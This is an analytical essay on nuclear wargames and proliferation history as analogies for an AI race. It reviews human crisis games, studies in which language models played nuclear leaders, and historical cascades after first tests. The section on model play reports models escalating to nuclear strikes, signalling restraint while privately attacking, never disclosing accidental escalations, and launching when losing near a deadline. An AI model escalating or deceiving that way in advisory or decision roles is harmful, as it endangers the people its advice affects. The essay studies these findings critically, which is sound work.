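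In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham write that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. California Insider's *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* reports that players used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 runs, and that China used them first in seven. Three runs ended in nuclear holocaust.

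*What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) reports that the Chinese teams knew the United States had more nuclear weapons but did not factor this into their decisions. In line with Wohlstetter's point about second strike, they reasoned that an all-out American attack was unlikely as long as it could not destroy China's whole arsenal. In two runs the American team launched a large first strike against China's nuclear forces, but enough mobile missiles survived for China to destroy several American cities and end the war on favourable terms.

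The United States had the larger arsenal in all 15 runs, so there was no version with equal arsenals for comparison. The finding is based on how the Chinese teams explained their choices, and people do not always know or say what influenced them. Repeating the game was still more informative than running it once. Some runs ended in ceasefires without any nuclear use, others in limited nuclear exchanges or global destruction, and a single run would have shown only one of these outcomes.

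*Avoiding the Brink* (2023) describes two exercises about Taiwan that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held in the summer of 2022. The exercises differed mainly in the size of China's nuclear arsenal, which was about 700 warheads in the first, set in 2027, and more than 1,000 in the second, set in 2030. Both Chinese teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out, and neither saw much reason to use the weapons early. In one exercise, China hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon after American attacks on its mainland.

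Each arsenal was used in only one exercise, so nobody can tell whether a difference between the two came from the extra 300 warheads or from the participants. The researchers called their insights tentative. Their main conclusion, that a more diverse and survivable arsenal gives China more ways to coerce, does not come from comparing the exercises, because China had a diverse arsenal in both. CNAS later ran two more exercises for *Over the Brink* (2024), but these dealt with a protracted war.

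The behaviour of the American players in 2022 may be more useful for thinking about AI. Many put too much trust in their larger arsenal and had trouble believing that China would use a nuclear weapon at all. The Chinese teams doubted that the United States would answer a limited nuclear strike with one of its own. Leading in a technology may therefore make a state worse at judging how a rival will behave, even if it gives the rival no extra reason for caution.

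The American lead in nuclear weapons did not impress the Chinese teams, because their own weapons could still do terrible damage. An American lead in AI would impress them as little only if China could do comparable damage to the United States while behind. If the leading system could disarm the other side, the size of the lead would matter a great deal.

### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the only one of these experiments that varied a factor related to AI. Twenty-nine players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, took part in two exercises in early 2023. They played Green State, which had a treaty to defend Orange State against Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one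 group learned how far Purple had built AI into its military, intelligence services and decision-making.

The researchers scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis always got worse. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites, airfields and ports with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

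Whether players knew about Purple's AI had no observable effect on their strategy. In both groups, most players combined several kinds of pressure, and no one relied on a single kind. The groups chose equally forceful responses on average, and they did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they attacked or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory.

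The third round is harder to fit with that conclusion. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes. Those who did not responded much more aggressively with conventional weapons, hoping to shock Purple into backing down, and this difference was statistically significant. A hint of this difference also appeared in the first round. Mid-level responses, which players used to probe Purple's abilities and resolve, made up 60% of choices in the group that lacked information and 36% in the group that had it.

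This result bears on whether rivals can see a threshold crossing. It suggests that governments unsure of a rival's AI might act more harshly than governments that know the rival is strong. But the evidence is thin. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. If these were independent and each had a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about one in four. Members of each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive player could have influenced everyone in the room, and the 29 players do not count as 29 independent tests.

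The trial found no effect on strategy, but this is weak evidence too. A trial of this size could detect only large effects. The groups differed in what players knew about Purple's AI, but none faced a rival without AI or one with clearly better AI, so the trial cannot show that an AI advantage makes no difference to strategy. CSIS recommends testing such differences in AI capability in future.

The trial also did not model the race to build AI. Purple's AI was a military tool that helped it process information during a dispute over territory. Nobody in the game announced a breakthrough, and players could not speed up their own research, sabotage a rival's data centre or cut off an ally's supply of chips. Green was Orange's patron in both groups, and the script had Purple attack Orange whatever Green did, so the trial cannot show whether a patron's AI protects an ally. Rautenbach wants governments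 to pay for many more experimental wargames about AI, but he too is concerned with military AI, specifically systems that advise nuclear commanders.

### Uncertainty and overconfidence

A much larger experiment found that one kind of uncertainty made players more cautious. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Argentina and Norway. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. The researchers randomly gave teams a secret cyber attack that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, a vulnerability to the same kind of attack in their own system, both, or neither.

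No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, but 9% did in the second, where the neighbour invaded and seemed to be considering nuclear use.

| What the team had | Share using nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 11% |
| Weakness only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

Teams with the weakness were more likely to say that it held them back, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work. Many strategists had expected the opposite, that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. Teams with the cyber weapon were bolder and often combined it with air strikes or raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces. The briefing described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness.

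These results need not contradict the CSIS trial. Schneider's teams were unsure whether their own weapons would work, while CSIS's players were unsure how a rival would make decisions, and a government could reasonably be cautious in one case and forceful in the other. Schneider and colleagues have far more data, but the 9% of their teams that used nuclear weapons amounts to about ten teams at most. Their result suggests that when a state crosses a threshold, the danger may come from that state. A government that believes it has a decisive new AI system could become reckless before its rivals do anything.

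Some teams responded to the weakness by giving junior commanders the authority to launch or by automating launches. Players can therefore respond to a new technology in ways that make accidents more likely, even if they show restraint by the usual measure, which is whether they fire.

### What the players' choices can show

Sample size limits even SIGNAL, which Reddie and Goldblum believed had produced the largest wargaming dataset to date. With 425 games, the estimated 2% effect has a wide margin of error, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of nuclear use to an increase of more than half. The lack of a significant effect therefore does not show that tailored weapons are safe. The problem would be worse for an experiment on patrons, because each run would need players for at least a patron, an ally and an enemy.

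How often players used nuclear weapons also depended heavily on the kind of game.

| Game | Players acted as | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL | Individuals competing for points | About 73% of games |
| CSIS and MIT | Military commanders | 8 of 15 runs |
| CNAS, 2022 | Chinese and American teams | 1 of 2 exercises |
| Schneider and colleagues | Cabinets of four to six people | No teams in the first scenario, 9% in the second |

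None of these figures is a forecast. *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and how useful the deterrence strategies built on those scenarios would be if the scenarios included the political difficulty of using nuclear weapons. The CSIS and MIT game deliberately left out most of that difficulty by making the players commanders. In Schneider's game, where teams played cabinets, one player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

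Reddie says that players who want to win have something at stake, but losing a game is far less serious than losing a city. Players also respond to rules that real decision-makers don't face. SIGNAL's players knew when the last round was coming and that nobody could retaliate after it. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, the share of games with nuclear use fell from about 73% to about 61% among games with only high-yield weapons. The estimated effect of tailored weapons on the odds of nuclear use rose from 2% to 24%, but was still not statistically significant. A game about an AI race would need to take particular care with its last round, because players who knew it was the last might gamble on a dangerous system without facing the consequences that real developers would.

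Researchers disagree about whether the players have to be experts. Pauly studied officials because the public does not make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*. Reddie and Goldblum recruited partly through a university laboratory and Amazon's online piecework marketplace, and found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer expert players. In their detailed results, however, players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first, while games with more people from national security jobs had more use of high-yield weapons. In 2024, Reddie still listed the comparison of expert and non-expert play as a question for further work.

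Schneider's players ranged from students to a former head of state, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience. That variety makes it less likely that her results reflect one profession's habits, but her team left it to future research to compare experts with others. For AI, who counts as an expert is unclear. Company executives and engineers would help decide how to respond to a rival's breakthrough, but most of these games drew on soldiers, officials and students. Schneider's session at Stanford came closest to including such decision-makers, because its players included technologists from Silicon Valley.

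Experienced players also bring fixed ideas. Over 30% of Schneider's teams without the cyber weapon included one in their plans for the second scenario, though nothing in the briefing indicated they had it. 59% of her players said they had thought of a real country while playing an invented one. CSIS acknowledges that experts tend to get things wrong and may not notice change. It would like to compare them with the public and recruit more players from outside the United States.

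The players' nationality matters most in the 15 runs about Taiwan. These runs show that Americans who study China for a living do not expect a larger American arsenal to impress Chinese leaders. This is a useful professional judgement about Chinese behaviour, but another 15 runs with similar players would mostly confirm that those players share it.

The organisers' beliefs may also affect the results. A tabletop exercise by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that Cancian lists among the advocates of a larger arsenal, also simulated a war over Taiwan. It indicated that the United States would face an acute shortage of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and that nuclear escalation could stay below a large-scale strategic exchange. In Cancian's game, no American team thought it lacked such weapons, and three runs ended in holocaust. Different scenarios might explain the different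 results, but each organisation's results supported the policy that it, or one of its authors, went on to recommend.

Random assignment partly solves this problem. If both groups contain the same mix of hawks and doves, their beliefs cannot easily explain a difference between the groups. But the difference may still depend on what players already think about the technology, as it did when Schneider's teams trusted the cyber weapon more than the briefing justified. Real leaders also act on such beliefs, so an experiment can be a fair guide to their behaviour if the players share their beliefs. Nuclear strategists have had decades to develop shared views about the bomb. CSIS's players had to judge a rival's AI in early 2023, and officials who have since worked with much stronger systems might judge it differently.

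## Nuclear crises played by language models

Schneider's experiment, one of the larger ones with human players, had only 115 teams. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play hundreds of games in a few hours. Some researchers hope that models can substitute for human players. Others study how the models themselves behave, because governments may come to rely on their advice.

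In the best-known experiment of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The press concluded that AI almost always uses nuclear weapons. The paper's finding about deadlines is more relevant here, because it seems to describe what might happen near the end of a race.

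### How the tournament worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne loosely based the two invented states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while State Beta had the larger army. Alpha was always the aggressor.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so a model could announce restraint and then attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne had ranked the 30 available actions from least to most escalatory. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. The next eleven were forms of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and the last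 ten were nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values.

The scoring rule affects how to read almost every result. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that got five points ahead won outright. If neither did, the side with more territory when time ran out won.

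Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts raised the option.

### Threats and nuclear use

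The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Each model has 14 games, because a game against a copy of itself counts twice, so one game changes a share by about seven percentage points.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical-use threshold | Strategic threat | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
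| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Two different results have the same figure, 95%, and news reports often conflated them. In 95% of games, both sides used nuclear signalling, such as moving weapons forward or carrying out a test as a warning. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, meaning that at least one side reached or passed the rung for a limited nuclear strike. His university reported the signalling figure in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave 95% as the rate of use.

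The figure for nuclear use is less reliable than the figure for signalling. Two of the rungs above the limited strike are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning. A side that jumped straight to either would count as crossing the tactical-use threshold without firing anything. Payne mentions three cases of strategic threats made without the full consequences of nuclear war, so the number of games in which a weapon went off may be a little lower than 20. The figure also includes accidents, which could turn a nuclear threat into a limited strike, one rung higher. Nuclear use was still very common, far more so than in Schneider's games with human cabinets.

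Both of GPT-5.2's full strategic wars were accidents. In one game it chose the final warning, and in the other it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these attacks as GPT-5.2's choices, but the main text is clear that they were not. Only Gemini chose full strategic war, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation.

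### What the threats achieved

Payne found that nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down, and that the opponent more often escalated in turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those at or above the tactical-use threshold. An appendix puts the second figure at 4 out of 28, or 14%, while *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's essay on the study, gives 25% for tactical use.

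This is the closest the tournament comes to a cascade, since when one side crossed a threshold, the other usually escalated further. But Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. If they seldom did so after any move, the nuclear step may not have changed their plans.

The measure can also miss cases where deterrence works. Payne counts a success only when the opponent steps down the escalation ladder, which in Schelling's terms is closer to compellence, a harder task than deterrence. If a nuclear threat stopped an opponent from going on to destroy a city, but the opponent stayed on the same rung, Payne would count a failure even though deterrence had worked.

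No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation. If one side conceded while its opponent pressed on, it immediately lost territory and got nothing in return, because the game did not allow a settlement.

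Another rule made threats less useful than strikes. Until someone used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities could gain no more territory than a much lower threat against military forces. Payne wanted this rule to preserve the barrier between threatening and using nuclear weapons, but it also meant that a model trying to win had a reason to cross that barrier.

### Games with a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against rival models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the tactical-use threshold in every game with a deadline and in one of six open-ended games, counting its game against itself twice, once for each side.

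GPT-5.2's stated reasoning fits its shift away from restraint. It was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won. Opponents had come to predict restraint from its earlier play, and their predictions were slow to change. Twice, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before it made its most extreme moves.

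This result might seem to apply to any race that ends when one side wins. A government that expected the first to reach superintelligence to stay ahead for good, and saw its rival about to get there, would be in much the same position as GPT-5.2 on the last turn, behind and with no later chance to recover. In the mineral scenario, too, the winner would take everything, and control of the deposits would decide technological leadership for a generation.

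But Payne warns that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The open-ended games dealt with alliances and with rising and declining powers, while the games with deadlines dealt with the minerals, a military standoff, a threat to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. The briefing for the expected attack said that success required "decisive nuclear action". The briefing for the overthrow scenario said that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those sentences as much as to the deadlines.

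There is some evidence that the deadline affected GPT-5.2's behavior. Payne reports that in early rounds, before he enforced the deadline, the model had also held back in the scenario about an expected attack. He does not say how many rounds there were.

The effect of deadlines was also largely confined to one model. On Payne's scale, where full conventional war is 100 and a limited nuclear strike is 450, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200 under a deadline. Claude's rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell slightly, from 183 to 180. If deadlines generally made players reckless, Claude and Gemini should have escalated more too, unless they were already so aggressive that a deadline made little difference.

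As in SIGNAL, players with a deadline knew exactly when the game would end, but the AI race has no scheduled last turn. Payne's result supports, at most, the hypothesis that the danger of a drastic move comes from the side that is losing and thinks its time is nearly up. Under that hypothesis, forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive would themselves be dangerous if rival governments believed them.

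### A patron with no ally to restrain

Payne's alliance scenario tested only one part of how patrons behave, which is how they respond to the risk of losing allies. In the briefing, three allies were watching the dispute and would reconsider their security ties if the player backed down, and four regional partners might go over to the rival.

No one played the allies, so they could not provoke a war, ask for help or defy an order to stand down. The scenario therefore could not test whether a patron can restrain an ally. It also did not test whether a patron's protection deters attacks on an ally, because the rival never had to decide whether such an attack would bring in the patron. It did test how far a patron would go to keep its credibility with allies, which varied with the model playing the patron.

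| Players in the alliance scenario | Highest step reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | Nuclear signalling | 40 turns |

In the third game, Alpha slowly lost territory for 40 turns and never went beyond signalling, even though, according to its briefing, it would lose its allies if it showed weakness. If human leaders differ as much, an enemy cannot judge a patron's resolve from its commitments alone.

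The tournament also could not show new states seeking the bomb, because its only two players both had nuclear weapons from the start. The models did write about cascades, but they got the idea from their instructions. In one game, Claude justified a major escalation by writing that accepting its losses would have "cascade effects globally". Its briefing for that scenario included the claim that backing down would trigger a cascade of challenges around the world. Payne lists alliance dynamics, extended deterrence and crises with more than two parties as subjects for future work.

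### Where the escalation comes from

The most direct criticism of the study comes from Panda and Reddie (2026), who argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement under pressure. In their view, games between models produce data about models, which are of little use for predicting how a conflict between human governments would go. Reddie helped design the SIGNAL experiment.

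The researchers were not surprised that the models escalated. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept defeat or end a war after limited nuclear use. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials tend to express their doubts in private, so a model that learns from published text gets a distorted picture of how governments think about nuclear war.

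If Panda and Reddie are right, model play cannot be an independent check on nuclear theory. Payne says his results support Schelling's ideas about commitment and Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, but the models' training data probably includes Schelling and Kahn, or at least work by many people who had read them. It probably also includes many articles comparing AI to nuclear weapons. If models playing a game about the AI race behaved like Cold War leaders, they might only be repeating the analogy that the game was supposed to test.

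Payne accepts part of this. He says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which found models more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. He also raises the possibility that the models are right and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons is weaker than people prefer to believe. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and perhaps no crisis has yet put enough pressure on the taboo to reveal this.

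League and Dawson offer a different explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. They expected escalation because earlier studies had found it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two of these studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found a tendency to escalate in five models, and in 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results in twelve newer ones.

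In League and Dawson's first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war but made some nuclear demonstrations. Next, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

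They suggest that models escalate because of the goals they are given in games rather than a built-in disposition. But they ran each version only a few times and do not name the models. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since his players had goals and chose moves from a menu. They propose running a single version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only the goals and how the model enters its moves. Their explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone runs that test.

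Payne's transcripts give it some support. In one game, Claude wrote that "my role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now". The results for GPT-5.2 in other studies also fit. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt said the state's leaders expected to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis, with no score and no opponent.

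| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A nuclear-armed rival, no deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne | A nuclear-armed rival, with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | One last move against a defenceless opponent | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with five options | Under 2% of answers |

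The rows for Payne use his tactical-use threshold, which includes some threats. These studies differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered, but a model that almost always launches in one study and almost never in another does not have a fixed tendency to launch.

The goals of the game cannot be the whole explanation either. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did, though both had the same instructions. In a game it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, but in only 37% when told to reason in Japanese, with the prompt in English both times. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, which would support Panda and Reddie's view that the training texts matter.

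A more detailed scenario may also lead to more restrained play. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and of a later war involving the United States, China and Russia. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and stalemates were the most common result. The side that used nuclear weapons first tended to do so when it was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was in danger. Cancian and Heginbotham's human players felt the most pressure to use them at a similar point. But Keay gave his model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, which partly explains the agreement.

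### Newer models

The companies have since replaced all three of Payne's models with newer ones, as he expected. There does not seem to be a published rerun of his tournament with the newer models. Touchent tested later Claude and Gemini models, as did Jensen and colleagues, but neither study is a replication because neither had two models play against each other over many turns.

Touchent's results bear on the deadline question because every decision in his game came in the final round. When reasoning in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly, and never when it was level or ahead. This fits the idea that the danger comes from a losing side that has run out of time. Other models did not follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs even when it was winning comfortably, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 launched more often when level than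 when losing.

In the multiple-choice study, all eight models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers about escalation, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Payne usually ran a given pair of models through a scenario only once, so a second tournament with the same models might produce quite different results.

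The choice of country also mattered. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when the question was about North Korea and 10% when it was about the United States. Results from invented states such as Alpha and Beta may not apply, then, to a game in which the same models play the United States and China.

Jensen and colleagues also used 25 scenarios in which models advised countries such as Japan, South Korea and Iran on whether to pursue nuclear weapons, a decision that could start or extend a cascade of new nuclear states. Every model advised against it in at least 99% of its answers. In another 25 scenarios, the models advised on how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme. They mostly chose a middle course, and DeepSeek, the most forceful model, chose the strongest intervention in 9% of its answers.

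This is very different from the Israeli game, in which Saudi Arabia responded to Iran's test by starting a weapons programme. But the study did not compare countries whose rivals had just tested a bomb with those whose rivals had not, so it cannot show whether a rival's test would change the advice. Models that escalate in one game and advise against building the bomb in another may just be giving the answer each question seems to call for.

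## What happened when states really crossed nuclear thresholds

Real governments have had to respond to a rival's first nuclear test several times since 1949, and most have moved more slowly than Saudi Arabia did in the Israeli game. Miller (2024) writes in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that the world has never had a rapid cascade of new nuclear states. A new one has appeared every seven years on average, most recently North Korea in 2006.

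Iran had not tested a weapon by mid-2026, so nobody knows how its neighbours would respond to a test. But from 2023 to 2026, Iran, Israel and the United States went through much of what the games had simulated, including strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

### Who followed whom

The table shows what other states did in the years around each first test.

| First test | Programmes begun afterwards | Programmes already under way | Programmes later dropped |
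|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | France and China, in the mid-1950s | Britain, since 1947 | Sweden, by the end of the 1960s |
| China, 1964 | India; Taiwan, in 1967 | Israel | Taiwan, for good in 1988 |
| India, 1974 | None clearly in response | Pakistan, since 1972 | South Korea, around the end of the 1970s |
| Pakistan, 1998 | None clearly in response | North Korea, Iran, Libya | Iran and Libya, in 2003 |
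| North Korea, 2006 | None | Perhaps Syria | Syria, after Israel bombed its suspected reactor in 2007 |

States did not always start nuclear programmes because another state had tested a bomb. China wanted the bomb mainly for its standing against the United States, especially after Washington committed to defending Taiwan in 1955, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*. Pakistan started its programme two years before India's test, after losing a war to India.

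In a few cases, though, a test clearly changed another country's plans. According to the Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves*, Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, wrote in April 1964 that nobody had sent the government a paper proposing nuclear weapons. China tested that October, and by the end of 1965 Indian scientists had permission to study nuclear explosives. Taiwan began its programme two years later. In May 1998 Pakistan tested about two weeks after India carried out a new round of tests.

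Pakistan could respond so quickly because it already had the weapons. India took almost ten years to go from China's test to its own.

The most important early response to the Soviet test came from the United States, which was already ahead. In January 1950, five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. A count of new nuclear states leaves out this kind of response. Yet such responses may be the better guide to AI, where the main rivals already have large programmes and can only speed them up or redirect them.

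### Why so few states followed

About 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons (Bleek 2017, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate*). The number of cascades in the record therefore depends on whether one counts all the states that started a programme or only those that acquired weapons.

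*Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, describes Bleek's dissertation on whether states are more likely to seek the bomb when their rivals do. Bleek is sceptical, and subtitled it "Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall". Israel is an example that supports his view. It had a weapons capability by the late 1960s and rivals all around it, yet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that no regional chain reaction followed. Iraq and Libya later tried to build weapons, but neither succeeded.

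In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?*, Miller replies that American officials predicted a cascade of proliferation and prevented it by acting on that prediction. Secretary of State Dean Rusk showed how worried they were in late 1963, when he said that 95% of American interest in a formal non-proliferation agreement was because of Communist China, according to the National Security Archive.

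Miller (2015), *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, also tries to explain why economic sanctions seem to work so badly against nuclear programmes. He argues that since the 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States. Washington therefore imposes sanctions mostly on states that have already decided to put up with them, and these usually fail.

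Miller's argument is hard to refute, because he can credit American pressure whenever a state does nothing. A better test would be what informed people expected before the pressure began. *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (1964), which American intelligence analysts finished five days after China's test, looked at India, Israel, Sweden, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada, among others, and identified only India as likely to become a nuclear state. If the analysts were right, most of the other states would not have built nuclear weapons even without American pressure, and Washington cannot take much credit for their restraint. But the analysts may have already assumed that American influence would hold back allies such as Japan and West Germany.

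In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann agreed that China's 1964 test made officials in Washington greatly fear a cascade. But he doubted that the test marked a sharp break, since some officials had already been worried.

Taiwan is the strongest evidence for Miller's view, because it started a programme after China's test and gave it up under American pressure. Elsewhere the evidence is consistent with both views. If Miller is right, the historical record is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because cascades stopped when a much stronger state set out to stop them, and no state has that kind of power over both the United States and China.

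### How Washington held West Germany back

In 1954 West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that his country would not make nuclear weapons, but American leaders were not sure he meant it. President Kennedy asked him about the promise when they met in November 1961. In a February 1963 memorandum to senior officials, *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler*, Kennedy still doubted that the West Germans would keep it.

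West Germany wanted a bomb, although the usual theory of alliances predicts that it would not. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, explains that the United States had given it perhaps the strongest commitment in American history. This included a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of troops, American nuclear weapons on West German soil and arrangements that gave West German soldiers physical access to those weapons. Gerzhoy's explanation is that an ally in a dangerous place can never be certain that its patron will stay. Even under American protection, 12 of the 27 states that had it during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

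Washington threatened to leave Europe. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that Kennedy told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" if West Germany broke its promise. This remark was not itself a threat to the West Germans, but it suggests that the threat was more than a bluff. The West Germans also had good reason to believe it, because Washington had actively considered leaving Europe throughout the 1950s and nobody else could have defended them against the Soviet Union.

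Alongside its threats, the Kennedy administration promoted a multilateral force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles that several NATO countries would run together. It hoped that a share in this force would satisfy West Germany and draw Britain and France away from their own nuclear programmes, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Other allies disliked the idea of West German participation, and it alarmed the Soviets. President Johnson dropped the plan, and West Germany began to show interest in the bomb again. Because the threat to leave was still in place, this renewed interest suggests that a threat does not restrain an ally for long if the ally loses faith in the promise that comes with it.

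The matter was not settled until the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so restraint took more than a decade in West Germany, compared with a few hours at Herzliya. West German conservatives feared that signing would leave the country defenceless against Moscow, and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty. His successor, Willy Brandt, had it signed in November 1969, soon after taking office, according to the National Security Archive. It came into force for West Germany in 1975. The Wilson Center's *The Persistent Legacy* adds that the country gained a voice in NATO's nuclear planning but never controlled the weapons.

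Threatening to withdraw troops from an ally can also backfire. In the late 1970s President Carter planned to pull American troops out of South Korea, which raised the risk that South Korea would build a bomb to replace them. He eventually gave up the plan.

Alexander Lanoszka, who studied West Germany, Japan and South Korea, thinks American coercion mattered less than people assume. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, he finds that an ally's reliance on its patron's economy or technology does more to halt a nuclear programme. If he is right, the United States may influence its allies' AI development more through their reliance on its chips than through its troops.

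### Allies that kept their bombs

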